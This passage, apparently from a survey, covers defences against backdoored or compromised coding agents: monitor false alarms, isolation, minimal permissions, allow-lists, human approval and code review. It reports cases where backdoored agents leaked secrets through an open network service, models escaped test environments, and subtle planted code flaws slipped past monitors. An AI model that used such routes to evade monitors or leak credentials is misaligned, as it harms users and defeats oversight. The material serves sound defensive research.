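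Real attacks are also rare. If one call in 10,000 is malicious and the monitor catches it, the other 9,999 calls will produce about 173 false alarms. Only one of about 174 alarms would then be a real attack, and most people would stop checking carefully long before they had investigated them all.

### Limits on what the agent can do

A harness can also restrict the agent without judging whether each call is malicious. Syros and colleagues point out that only the agent's privileges limit the damage a harmful tool call can do.

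| Limit | What it can prevent | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: the agent works on a copy of the project in a separate environment | Damage to the user's other files, settings and stored credentials | Damage to the copy, and leaks through any open connection |
| Minimal permissions: the agent gets only the tools and access the task needs | Use of unrelated tools, accounts and data | Misuse of the tools it does need |
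| Allow-lists: only approved commands or network addresses work | Unknown programs and contact with the attacker's server | Harm done through something on the list |
| Human approval: a person confirms risky actions | Obviously harmful commands, if the person reads them | Commands that look like ordinary work |

Isolation would have contained most of the damage from the three payloads that Syros and colleagues tested. If the agent deletes its working files, the user loses only a copy. If it changes the command-line settings, the change affects only a temporary environment that the user doesn't type in. Blocking outside connections would stop an attacker from reaching the machine.

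However, the isolation has to be complete. Haryati and Zychlinski put their backdoored agent behind a firewall that blocked everything except one basic network service, which most such environments leave open. The agent still leaked the secret with five of the six tool-call formats they tried. Restricting that service to approved addresses stopped the leak and left a record of the attempt. Cutting off the network also worked, as did removing the command tool, but a coding agent can't run tests without that tool.

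They also advise companies to keep long-lived credentials out of the agent's environment so that the agent can't read and leak them. Companies can then plant a fake credential as an alarm, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

Even leading AI companies make mistakes with isolation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment through a vulnerable package service, and how a configuration error let one of Meta's models reach the internet. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict limits, checks those limits before each run with probes that try to get around every restriction and confirm that permitted actions still work. If a required probe fails, the system discards the environment and starts a new one.

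Minimal permissions include both a short list of tools and limits on how the agent uses them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) covers whether the current step needs the tool, which files or addresses the call may name, how much data the call returns, and what authority the agent can pass to a helper. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may need to run the project's tests, but not to read the user's email.

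Limits that are too strict block legitimate work, so that paper recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. *Aletheia* (2026) finds unnecessary permissions in a project's rules for coding agents by running the task with full access, removing permissions one at a time and checking whether the agent can still finish.

Human approval works best for rare, serious actions. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users review each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the model keeps giving good results. A backdoored model would also give good results until its trigger appeared. Some harnesses therefore automate part of the decision. Google describes a system that uses fixed rules to allow an action, block it or ask the user. According to *Ajar* (2026), a study of such defences, Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to block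 irreversible or destructive calls. This should help prevent file deletion, but it may miss a small change to a settings file, which is neither irreversible nor obviously destructive.

### When the harm is in the code itself

All these limits apply to payloads that are commands. They do little when the payload is a small flaw in the code the user asked for, because the agent must be allowed to edit that code. The user then brings the flaw out of the isolated environment with the rest of the work. Mada's marker line in kernel repairs would have passed through in this way.

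Such a flaw can be very small. *NameTrap* (2026) studied how misleading variable names lead coding agents to write vulnerable code, an attack that needs no tampering with the model. Some of the flaws were a single ordinary library call, such as one that uses an outdated method to compute a file's fingerprint. Adding that call would look like a normal edit to a tool-call monitor. The planted files also passed functional tests, and the study concludes that defenders have to inspect the code the agent writes.

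A security scanner can find some of these flaws, including all the successful ones in Tran and colleagues' formatting experiment. But an attacker could choose training examples that scanners miss, like the ones GPT-4 rewrote for the 2024 attack on code completion.

Software projects faced this problem before coding agents existed. In the XZ Utils attack of 2024, which *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) cites, attackers infiltrated a widely used compression library and added code to its repository that allowed unauthorized remote logins on systems that relied on it. The paper proposes checking for hidden backdoors when programmers submit code and again before release.

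The same checks work on an agent's code whether or not anyone suspects the model. A project can also bar an agent from approving or releasing its own changes, so that someone else has to review them first. The reviewer then has to treat the agent like an unknown contributor and look for flaws even in code that fixes the bug and passes every test.
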